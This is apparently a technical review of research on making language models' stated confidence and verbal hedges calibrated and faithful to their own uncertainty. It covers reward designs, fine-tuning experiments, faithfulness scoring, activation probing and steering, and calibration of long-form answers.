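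Ma and colleagues' own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), uses separate rewards for the answer and the stated confidence. The model attempts each problem eight times, each time writing its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. A correct answer earns one point. The confidence loses points in proportion to its distance from a target that combines the share of the eight attempts that were correct with whether this attempt was correct. During the update, the answer reward affects only the text before the marker and the confidence reward affects only the text after it, so the model never gains by changing its answer to make its confidence look more accurate.

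On average across five math tests, DCPO reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128. The model's accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with plain RLVR and no request for confidence. RLCR reached nearly the same ECE, 0.139, but its accuracy was lower, at 56.5%. DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy, though it also had a better AUROC on the 2024 competition problems, 0.91 against 0.82. On one set of programming problems, plain RLVR solved 32.0%, DCPO 31.4% and RLCR 26.7%.

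The confidence reward in DCPO uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule, instead of squared error. If the target were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that states confidence c and has probability p of being right would have an expected penalty of p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. This is linear in c, so the model would do best to state 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. Using the share of successful attempts as the target removes this problem, but mixing the two targets brings part of it back. With equal weights and a 60% success rate, the target is 80% for right attempts and 30% for wrong ones, so a model that can't tell them apart does best by stating 80% instead of 60%.

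Ma and colleagues proved that their method yields the right confidence, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. In practice the distortion seems to have been small. Even the variant that used only right-or-wrong targets had an average ECE of 0.138. This may be because training lasted only about 120 steps, or because the model solved most problems either nearly always or nearly never, which would leave little room for the distortion.

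The main experiments tested models on the same kind of task they were trained on, either math or code, so they give much less evidence about unfamiliar tasks than Damani and colleagues' experiments do.

Forecasting gives another reason to keep the rewards separate. Singh (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, reports that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule should produce calibrated forecasters but worsens calibration in practice. Ordinary training also corrupted the written reasoning, so the forecast no longer followed from it. Excluding part of the text from the training update prevented this.

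### Confidence training that failed

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered his experiment, including the results that would make him stop. He used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that answered 57% of his trivia questions correctly and gave almost every answer near-maximum confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.55, close to chance. A probe reached 0.84, so the model contained a good deal of information about whether its answers were correct that its stated confidence left out.

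To teach the model to express that information, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model on its most common answer followed by the target confidence, using only the 1,107 questions where that answer was right to avoid teaching it false answers.

The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.51 and accuracy to 50%. The filter had removed nearly every example with a low confidence target, so the model learned to state 95% confidence every time.

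Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions and repeated the training, in a run he had not registered in advance. The AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.50, so the gain came from the content of the targets and not from practice with the format. The trained model wrote 5% or 95% after almost every answer, in about equal numbers. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. A developer could fix that error by relabeling the two levels. However, accuracy on trivia stayed at 50%, so the model's better judgment came with a loss of seven or eight percentage points in accuracy.

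The first attempt failed because the model saw no examples of low confidence. Reinforcement learning can fail for a similar reason, even with a correct reward, because a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

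They show that the push toward any confidence level equals the probability that the model states it, multiplied by how much better than average it scores. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, but states 95% confidence in 99 attempts out of 100 and 60% in the other one. The push toward 60% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each number half the time. Stating 60% would score higher, but the push toward it is weak because the model almost never states it.

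When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few favored numbers until the average matched its accuracy, without learning which answers deserved lower confidence. From an easier math test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39% but its average confidence fell by only 10%. Ma and colleagues, however, found that RLCR raised the same model's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75, so the size of this problem seems to depend on the training setup.

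Wang and colleagues propose fixing this with a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then draw equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model sees low and middling confidence as often as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, which addresses the concern behind Cacioli's filter. Across 16 tests and five reinforcement learning methods, starting from this model improved calibration and discrimination, with comparable accuracy.

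Joglekar and colleagues' confession training did not carry over to factual errors, but this is less damaging to confidence training than it may seem. A model has to detect that a particular answer is wrong to confess the error, but it can state 60% confidence accurately if it can estimate how often it is right on similar questions. It could be perfectly calibrated at 60% without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong.

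Training has helped less with identifying which particular answers are wrong. On mostly factual and mixed tests, the AUROCs after RLCR and ConfTuner were between about 0.67 and 0.69, and Cacioli's exploratory result was only 0.77. On two sets of competition math problems, however, DCPO reached 0.91 and 0.95, close to the level that Yona and colleagues' simulation requires. It may be easier for a model to check its work in mathematics than to check a date it has recalled, although the math tests were also small.

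### Labels that go out of date

Supervised confidence training needs examples labeled by whether the model answers them correctly. These labels can become outdated if the developer trains the model further. The model may learn to answer a question that was labeled unknown, and training on the old label then teaches it to doubt its correct answer or decline to give it.

The mismatch can be large. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 40% to 62% during training, so confidence labels collected from the base model would have been about 22 points too low on average by the end. Labels can also end up too high. Cacioli collected his from a model that answered 57% of his trivia questions correctly, but the model fine-tuned on them answered 50% correctly.

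The right confidence for a question changes as the model improves. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids outdated labels because it grades the current model's new answers at every step. Damani and colleagues suggest that having to keep adjusting may be why RLCR generalized to unfamiliar tests better than a separate rater did. Ma and colleagues tested a version of DCPO that learned calibration from responses the current model had not produced. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3% and its ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223. This is the closest experiment to a test of outdated labels, though old responses differ from new ones in more than their labels.

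A developer could also collect new labels after each round of training. By Li and colleagues' count, an earlier method called SaySelf used nine million sampled answers to build its labels, while ConfTuner uses 2,000. Repeated labeling would therefore be practical with ConfTuner but not with SaySelf, at least for a large model.

Whichever method a developer uses, confidence training has to come last or run alongside the rest of post-training. A later round of plain RLVR could raise both accuracy and overconfidence. Adding a search tool also changes which questions the assistant can answer, even though the model stays the same.

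### From these experiments to a chat assistant

Except for GPT-4o, a large commercial model, all the models in these experiments had about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A separate small model rated GPT-4o's answers. A larger model may be easier to train, since Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size. But frontier developers also do much more reinforcement learning, which may make their models more prone to stating high confidence and so harder to train. No published experiment on a frontier model shows which effect is larger.

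The need for questions with checkable answers is a greater obstacle. Every method here needs each answer marked right or wrong, so the researchers trained on short factual questions, math problems and programming tasks. Damani and colleagues used only math problems with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable. Many requests to a chat assistant, such as for advice on a lease or a summary of a long email, don't have one answer that a program can check. A grader that is sometimes wrong would train the assistant to predict the grader's verdict instead of whether the answer is correct.

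The form of the output differs too. These models write a number after a finished answer because the training format or a prompt requires one. A developer following OpenAI's Model Spec would need the same judgment to appear as ordinary hedges at the right places in a reply. Of these results, only ConfTuner's experiment with hedging phrases comes close to this, and Li and colleagues list complex conversations as an open question.

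Extra computation is the smallest of these problems. ConfTuner trains a small model in minutes. DCPO adds almost no computation to RLVR, since it reuses the eight attempts that the training already samples. RLCR's responses on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, against 92 for RLVR, but leaving out the written analysis cut them to 113 and kept most of the calibration. Better confidence can also save money. Li and colleagues sent a small model's least confident answers to GPT-4o for correction, and accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when the trained model chose which answers to send than when the untrained one did.

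No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that it trains a deployed assistant with a Brier-type reward or a separate reward for confidence. This is weak evidence that none does, because developers rarely publish the details of their rewards. Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell sharply from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some training of this kind could explain the drop, but a simple reward for declining to answer could explain it equally well, and that reward did little to improve stated confidence in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

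## Whether stated confidence reflects the model's own uncertainty

Faithfulness compares how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives that answer. Unlike the training methods in the previous section, it doesn't require a person or program to mark each answer right or wrong.

Suppose most websites give the wrong closing day for a small museum, and an assistant repeats that day in all twenty attempts. If it states the day without hedging, the reply is wrong but faithful, because its confident wording matches the consistency of the assistant's answers.

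Another assistant writes "I think" whenever it is asked about an obscure museum. Over many such questions it is right 60% of the time, so "I think" may well be calibrated as a way of expressing 60% confidence. But for some of these museums it gives the same day on every attempt, and for others it gives a different day each time. It uses the same words in both cases, so its hedges are unfaithful to its own uncertainty.

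An assistant can also hedge every answer. One that is right 70% of the time and always says it is about 70% sure has zero calibration error. Its hedges are faithful only for the answers it would repeat about 70% of the time, and they don't help the visitor judge its answer about any particular museum.

Unlike calibration, faithfulness applies to a single reply, because a researcher can ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. For Yona and colleagues, a faithful "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which is a weaker claim than most users take it to mean.

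### Scoring one reply

Researchers score faithfulness claim by claim, using two numbers between 0 and 1. Intrinsic confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree with the claim. Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, defined as the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone.

Faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

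Suppose an assistant describes a small museum in three claims.

| Claim | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is on the main square. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It is closed on Mondays. | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| It may have opened in 1962. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The gaps average 0.23, so the reply scores 0.77. Nearly all the loss comes from the closing day, which the assistant states without hedging but gives in only four out of ten attempts. If it had hedged that claim as strongly as it hedged the opening date, the score would be 0.93.

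*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to measure both stated confidence and the tested model's own uncertainty. Gemini split each reply into claims, rated how decisive each one sounded, and compared each claim with 20 further replies to the same question. A supporting reply counted 1, a contradicting one 0, and one that didn't mention the matter 0.5. Gemini's decisiveness ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with people's ratings, on both short answers and longer texts. That is good enough to compare models on average, but not to trust the score of any one sentence.

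### What the averaged score means

A simple average over many replies would overrate a model that never hedges. If nine answers in ten have an intrinsic confidence of 1 and the tenth has 0.2, a model that states them all flatly scores 0.92. Researchers therefore sort replies into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands equally. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A perfectly faithful model scores 1.

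Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness has no relation to its confidence, and report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. The figure of 0.5 is right for a model that always sounds certain. Its faithfulness in each band equals its intrinsic confidence there, and that averages 0.5 across the bands. It is wrong for a model that always sounds half sure. Such a model is never off by more than 0.5 and is off by 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75. If decisiveness is always d, the score is

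1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2

which gives 0.5 at d = 1, 0.66 at d = 0.8 and 0.75 at d = 0.5. Any model whose wording ignores its own uncertainty therefore lands somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75, as long as every band has some answers in it. The whole range reported for leading models fits that description. It doesn't prove that their hedges are uninformative, since a model that hedges in the right places but too timidly can score 0.75 as well. But the score alone can't tell the two apart, and a gain from 0.5 to 0.7 could come from hedging more everywhere.

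### Prompting for faithful hedges

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They mostly wrote flat assertions, with decisiveness near 1 even where their answers varied widely. A short request to express uncertainty, with the best wording chosen for each set, raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Model size hardly mattered. Qwen2.5 scored 0.59 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.62 with 72 billion. Average decisiveness reliably rose with average confidence from one setting to another in only two of the 16 models.

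MetaFaith uses a second model to write a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that describes the assistant as keenly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. To test which part mattered, Liu and colleagues also tried prompts with the hedging advice but without the description. The table gives cMFG on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Where it gives two numbers, they are for prompts written by two different models.

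| Model | Short request | Hedging advice only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The advice on hedging accounts for roughly half to three quarters of the gain. Telling a model that it is good at sensing its uncertainty adds 0.03 to 0.07. Accuracy held up, and human judges preferred the MetaFaith replies to those from the short request 83% of the time, which is evidence about what readers like.

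A model that sounded half sure about everything would score 0.75, and no model in the table scores higher. These gains probably don't all come from sounding half sure regardless of the question, but cMFG can't show how much of them does.

### Whether a hedging phrase keeps its meaning

The judge in *MetaFaith* rates phrases as a person would understand them. A model that consistently used "perhaps" in an unusual sense would therefore look unfaithful, even though a user or a program could learn what it meant by the word.

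Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models' hedges reflect their own uncertainty. They used 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing it. If a model's "I think" sentences agree with its other attempts 80% of the time, "I think" stands for 80% confidence in that model on that task.

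Within one set of questions, the meanings of phrases were fairly stable. The average confidence for a phrase came within 0.08 to 0.16 of the model's actual confidence in new sentences. When these averages were applied to a different set, the error was larger for every model, between 0.12 and 0.29. Part of the reason is that, in several models, the confidence behind a phrase tended to be higher on sets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" reflected more confidence in an easy subject than in a hard one.

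The bigger problem is that the phrases barely differ in the confidence they stand for. The spread of their average confidences was about 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and about 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean were 0.80, most of Gemini's phrases would stand for something between about 0.74 and 0.86. A reader would be wrong to take "possibly" from such a model as much weaker than "very likely".

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one task to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen3 model they tested and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges is therefore much more informative than which hedge it uses.

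They also gave four of the models a MetaFaith-style prompt, and in all four the phrases' meanings moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. One would expect this if the prompt mainly makes a model hedge more, rather than hedge more selectively.

### Hedges in a reasoning model's working

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, full of phrases such as "wait, let me check". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined whether this hesitation reflects the model's own uncertainty. They scored individual steps of the working and estimated the model's intrinsic confidence from token probabilities, activations and resampling. For resampling, they restarted the model at a given step ten times and counted how often it continued consistently.

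The three estimates of the models' uncertainty disagreed about the same text. Over whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with resampling. Whether these models are faithful therefore depends heavily on which estimate is used.

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions of them fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence rose slightly, whether measured from token probabilities or activations. The Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, and its internal confidence fell by at most 0.09. Fine-tuning made the models' language more hesitant but left their internal confidence about the same.

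MetaFaith's prompts barely changed the average faithfulness of reasoning models. (Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model uses, so their scores can't be compared with the cMFG figures above.) Yona and colleagues cite other studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than non-reasoning models. The two findings can both be true, since a model's reasoning may include hesitation that doesn't reflect its uncertainty, while its final answer still comes with a reasonable confidence score.

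### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

The loose connection between a model's wording and its uncertainty may have a cause inside the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such a cause in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open families.

Researchers had each model attempt every question 50 times to measure its success rate on that question. They fitted a probe to predict this rate from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it answered. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when the prompt asked only for a rating.

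A probe of this kind is a direction in activation space along which the predicted quantity increases. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04. Any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so these two are about as related as chance would make them. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found the same thing, with an average angle of 76 to 80 degrees against 79 for random sets. The model carries information about whether it will succeed, but the confidence it states is based on something else.

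They found a worse relation when the prompt asked for a confidence and a solution together. With a slightly different method of finding the directions, they measured a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated itself, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". That name is too strong, because their prompt asked for the rating first and they took the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt volunteered hedges, which always come in the same reply as the answer.

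To connect the two directions, they used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it writes. The pattern was the average difference between the activations behind high and low confidence ratings of the same question, so it didn't reflect differences in difficulty between questions. Adding it raised Mistral's average stated confidence on math problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Patterns from the base models also changed the stated confidence of the fine-tuned versions, so post-training had not erased them.

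Miao and Ungar then used the probe to set the steering strength for each question. If the probe predicted a 30% success rate, they steered the model to state about 30%. The table shows the results on math problems. The gap is the distance between stated confidence and success rate on each question, averaged across questions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
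| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

This is a large improvement, and it needed no retraining. The probe learned to predict the model's chance of being right, which requires an answer key. Despite the paper's title, this differs from faithfulness as Yona and colleagues define it, which concerns the model's consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times has a consistency of 1 and a success rate of 0. The method also needs a separate request for the confidence, and Miao and Ungar don't know whether the result holds in larger models. The probe may be detecting math problems that are hard in general rather than reading the model's own state, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

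### The feasibility argument

Yona and colleagues think that models may never separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough, because that requires matching the outside world. They argue that faithfulness only requires matching the model's own confidence, which anyone with the model's weights can compute. A faithful model would detect that its confidence is 60% and choose a suitable hedge, whether or not 60% corresponds to the truth. They conclude that better training can in principle make models faithful.

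Training for faithfulness has a practical advantage over training for calibration. Calibration rewards need answers that a program can check, while a faithfulness target needs only the model, a supply of questions and a judge that can spot contradictions. A developer could therefore train on requests that have no answer key, and could generate new labels by sampling again as the model changed.

But a model can't necessarily report a quantity just because it can be computed from the weights. The weights also determine how a model would answer any question, yet the model can't necessarily predict its answers. The evidence on this is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and took its success as a sign that it had inside information about itself. Song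 and colleagues compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities they give to sentences, and found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

A developer could get around the difficulty by adjusting the stated confidence outside the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that takes a finished answer and a separate estimate of confidence, which may come from token probabilities or repeated sampling, and rewrites the answer so that its hedges match the estimate. The model doesn't need to sense its own uncertainty. This makes calibrated hedging feasible for an assistant as a whole product, though it takes extra computing. Whether a model can do the same unaided in a single reply is still an open question.

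### Whether consistency is the right target

The argument also assumes that the model has a definite internal confidence to report. Researchers usually measure this confidence by how often sampled answers agree, which depends on temperature, a setting the developer chooses. Suppose a model gives Monday a probability of 60% and Tuesday 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it answers Monday 69% of the time, and near zero it does so almost every time, though its knowledge of museums is the same at every setting.

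Post-training can have the same effect permanently, since rewarding only right answers pushes this model toward saying Monday every time. A perfectly faithful assistant would then have to say Monday without hedging, however often it was wrong. A developer could raise the faithfulness score of an assistant that never hedges by making it repeat the same answers more consistently. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the base model is often the best guide to what a model knows, and they list preserving its uncertainty through post-training as an open problem. This implies that stated confidence should not simply match whatever uncertainty the finished assistant has.

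Other measures might avoid this, but they give different results, as the study of reasoning traces showed. Liu and colleagues report leaving other measures of uncertainty out of their main experiments because those measures matched the models' decisiveness poorly in preliminary ones. A measure chosen partly because it agrees with the wording will make the wording look more faithful.

Consistency misses many errors. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three extra samples all repeated the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A faithful assistant would state those six errors without a hedge. Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones less well (AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79) than the numbers the models stated when asked (0.96 and 0.94). Training an assistant to report its agreement exactly could have made it less useful on these questions.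 The size of the difference is uncertain because three samples measure agreement only crudely and the test had just 100 questions. Agreement is still far better than chance, and hedges that followed it would be more useful than those most assistants now volunteer.

### Copying the style of hedging

Yona and colleagues themselves raise the other main objection. A model may learn the style of faithful uncertainty from simple rules, such as always hedging when a question contains a rare name, without drawing on its internal state. The fine-tuned models that copied DeepSeek-R1's hesitations, for example, learned to sound uncertain without those hesitations reflecting their own uncertainty.

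Such a model would lack what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you know about without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from how you look and what you say. Apparent self-knowledge in a model can turn out to be this kind of inference from the outside. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could tell its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, but Song and colleagues found that the model was relying on surface cues in the text, which anyone could use.

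An assistant might say "I think" because it follows a rule, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, and not because it is uncertain. This may not matter to a visitor asking about a museum, as long as the rule usually matches the model's uncertainty. When it doesn't, the assistant may hedge about an obscure museum even though it can answer reliably, or state a guess about a temporary closure at the Louvre as fact. A test on ordinary questions would seldom catch these errors, because models are usually less certain about obscure subjects.

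The evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence reflects a model's own uncertainty. Miao and Ungar cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who altered activations and concluded that a model stores its confidence near the end of its answer and that this confidence reflects more than token probabilities. They also cite Seo and colleagues (2026), who traced overconfidence to stated numbers that don't depend on the model's answer.

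### An experiment that would tell

A good test would change a model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same. Researchers could make two copies of an assistant that has finished its training in hedging, then fine-tune copy A on plain text that gives the closing days of 500 obscure museums, and copy B on the same kind of text about 500 others. They would then ask both copies about all 1,000 museums in identical wording, and measure how consistently each copy answers and how strongly it hedges.

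If the assistant's hedging reflects its own uncertainty, copies A and B will each hedge less than the other on the museums they have learned, and the differences in hedging will match the differences in consistency. If the assistant follows a rule about rare names, the two copies will hedge alike, because the names are the same. Both copies see the same amount of text in the same style, so a general drift toward unhedged statements would cancel out.

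One problem remains, since the text of an answer the copy has learned may differ from that of one it has made up. To control for this, a researcher can give the questions and answers to another model of similar ability and have it predict how consistent the answers are. The assistant's hedges would show privileged access only if they predicted its consistency better than the other model did.

Some existing work resembles parts of this design. Yona and colleagues list comparisons between models, experiments that plant a concept in a model's activations, and games in which a model gains by acting on its own confidence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applied real and sham interventions to the computations of eight open models and asked the models to report on them. For only two of the eight, the confidence attached to the reports predicted their correctness better than chance, with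 AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.59. Reporting an unfamiliar disturbance is probably harder than recognizing that a closing day is unknown, so this result is weak evidence against the feasibility claim. It is a stronger reason to require the two-copy test before believing that an assistant's hedges come from its own uncertainty.

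## Long answers and conversations

Nearly every experiment described so far used questions with one short answer, so researchers could compare one stated confidence with one verdict. A chat reply of several paragraphs can be right in some places and wrong in others. Suppose a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. An assistant that wrote "I'm about 60% sure of this" above the reply would be calibrated, but the reader wouldn't know which claim to check. The reader might discard the reply, although at least nine of its claims are very probably right.

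A long answer also lets the assistant choose which claims to make. It can write that a museum closes one day a week without naming the day, which is unlikely to be wrong but nearly useless. It can also add obvious facts. A reply with four true claims and one false one is 80% accurate, and adding fifteen truisms about Paris raises that to 95%, but this doesn't help a visitor if the false claim was the museum's closing day. A score that averages accuracy over claims rewards both vagueness and padding unless the test penalizes them.

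Errors within one reply also tend to occur together. If the assistant confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography it writes is wrong. Ten claims from one reply are therefore weaker evidence about calibration than answers to ten separate questions.

### One request, several kinds of uncertainty

An American planning five days in Paris in May might write, "I take a blood pressure tablet at 8 every morning in New York. When should I take it there, will I need a raincoat, and is it selfish to leave my father on his own?" A full reply would contain at least five kinds of statement.

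| Kind of statement | Example | What "70% sure" could mean | Who could score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | 8 a.m. in New York is 2 p.m. in Paris | Seven in ten such claims are true | A program or person with a reliable reference |
| Prediction | It will rain during the stay | It rains on seven in ten trips with this forecast | Anyone, after the trip |
| Judgment | It is better to keep to New York time for the tablet | Seven in ten pharmacists would agree, or the advice suits seven in ten such patients | A panel of pharmacists, or a study that follows patients |
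| Reading of an unclear question | The tablet is a slow-release one | Seven in ten people who write this take a slow-release tablet | The user |
| Matter with no correct answer | It isn't selfish to go | Seven in ten people would say so, or the assistant leans that way | Nobody |

Only the checkable fact works like the test questions in earlier sections. The prediction is nearly as easy to score, since the Brier score was developed for weather forecasts, but scoring has to wait until the outcome is known. The judgment can't be scored until someone chooses what the confidence means, and the two meanings in the table can give different percentages. For example, every pharmacist might recommend advice that suits only 70% of patients.

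An assistant could report how many people would call the trip selfish, and researchers could check that number with a survey. But this would answer a question about public opinion, which the user didn't ask.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by an unclear question from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge. Standard calibration metrics treat the two alike, although they call for different responses. The paper suggests abstaining in the first case and looking things up or training further in the second. For the tablet question, asking the user what the tablet is called would be better than abstaining.

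Yona and colleagues add a third source of uncertainty, which they call normative, where the model is unsure how it is supposed to behave. They conclude that a single confidence score isn't enough, and that a hedge should make the source of the doubt clear to the user. "It depends which tablet you take" and "I don't remember the guidance for that tablet" might both come with 70% confidence, but the user can resolve the first doubt by naming the tablet.

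### From a reply to scored claims

Research on long answers mostly deals with checkable facts. Researchers split the answer into claims, check each one, assign it a confidence, and may then put that confidence into words, with each step introducing its own errors.

Another language model usually splits the answer into claims. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by scoring whole sentences from 0 to 1, partly because they are easier for people to interpret and need no extra processing. But a score of 0.5 for "The Louvre, which opened in 1793, is closed on Tuesdays" could mean that one of its two claims is right, or that the whole sentence has an even chance of being right. Scoring each claim separately removes that ambiguity, but splitting can separate a claim from its condition, for example by turning "If your tablet is slow-release, you can wait" into "You can wait".

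Automated fact-checking can introduce many errors. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with up to the first 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article, without seeing the confidences. It marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted. The researchers reviewed those 20 and changed 15 to "supported" or "insufficient evidence", leaving 5 contradicted. As in their trivia test, they reviewed only the verdicts that went against the model.

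Another 12 claims were excluded because the article didn't have enough information to show whether they were true. These are probably the more obscure claims, where a reader most needs to know how sure the assistant is.

The confidence can come from a number the model writes, from token probabilities or from repeated sampling, each of which has the weaknesses described in earlier sections. Sampling is harder to use on long text because two biographies of the same person may mention different details. A claim that appears in only two of ten replies may be doubtful, or it may just be a detail that the other eight didn't need.

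*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* puts the score into words using a list of hedging expressions with known typical meanings. The system represents its confidence as a distribution instead of a single number, shortlists the 30 expressions whose average meaning is closest, picks five, and gives them to a model that rewrites the answer. The rewriting model could change a claim while changing its tone. A reply with a hedge in every sentence is also tiring to read. Yona and colleagues suggest marking only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code. This is easier to read, but the unmarked parts then have to be reliable.

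### Calibration defined by the reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score a long text by the predictions a reader makes after reading it, without first splitting the text into claims. The reader asks for a paragraph on some subject, reads it, and later faces a related question. The reader then assigns probabilities to the possible answers, perhaps 60% to one and 40% to another. The model counts as calibrated for that reader if the reader's predictions are calibrated.

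The definition ties calibration to decisions. Band and colleagues build on a proof that a person with calibrated predictions can correctly estimate the average outcome of each choice, and so pick the best one. For example, a doctor who reads that a diagnosis is 60% likely, with two named alternatives, can weigh treatments better than one who receives a confident wrong diagnosis or a refusal to answer.

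Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, in two stages. They turned trivia questions with known answers into requests for a paragraph. In the first stage, the model wrote many paragraphs for each request, and a larger model merged them into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one music group and 5% another, the merged paragraph would give them confidences of about 90% and 5%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the merged paragraphs.

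The second stage used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader saw the paragraph and the original trivia question and assigned probabilities to the answers it found in the text. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer, so a probability of 60% earned about −0.5 and a probability of 5% earned about −3. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so it is also a proper scoring rule. The simulated reader consisted of two small models, one that listed the candidate answers and one that assigned the probabilities, because paying people to read every training paragraph would have cost too much.

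For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model with reinforcement learning to be factually correct, without expressing confidence. The calibrated model had a much lower ECE, measured on the readers' predictions, and its accuracy was as good or better. Both results held for simulated readers and for paid human readers, whom the researchers told to ignore what they already knew. With simulated readers, they also held on science exam questions and biomedical questions, which the training hadn't covered. The calibrated model was small, but its ECE was comparable to GPT-4's, though GPT-4 was far more accurate.

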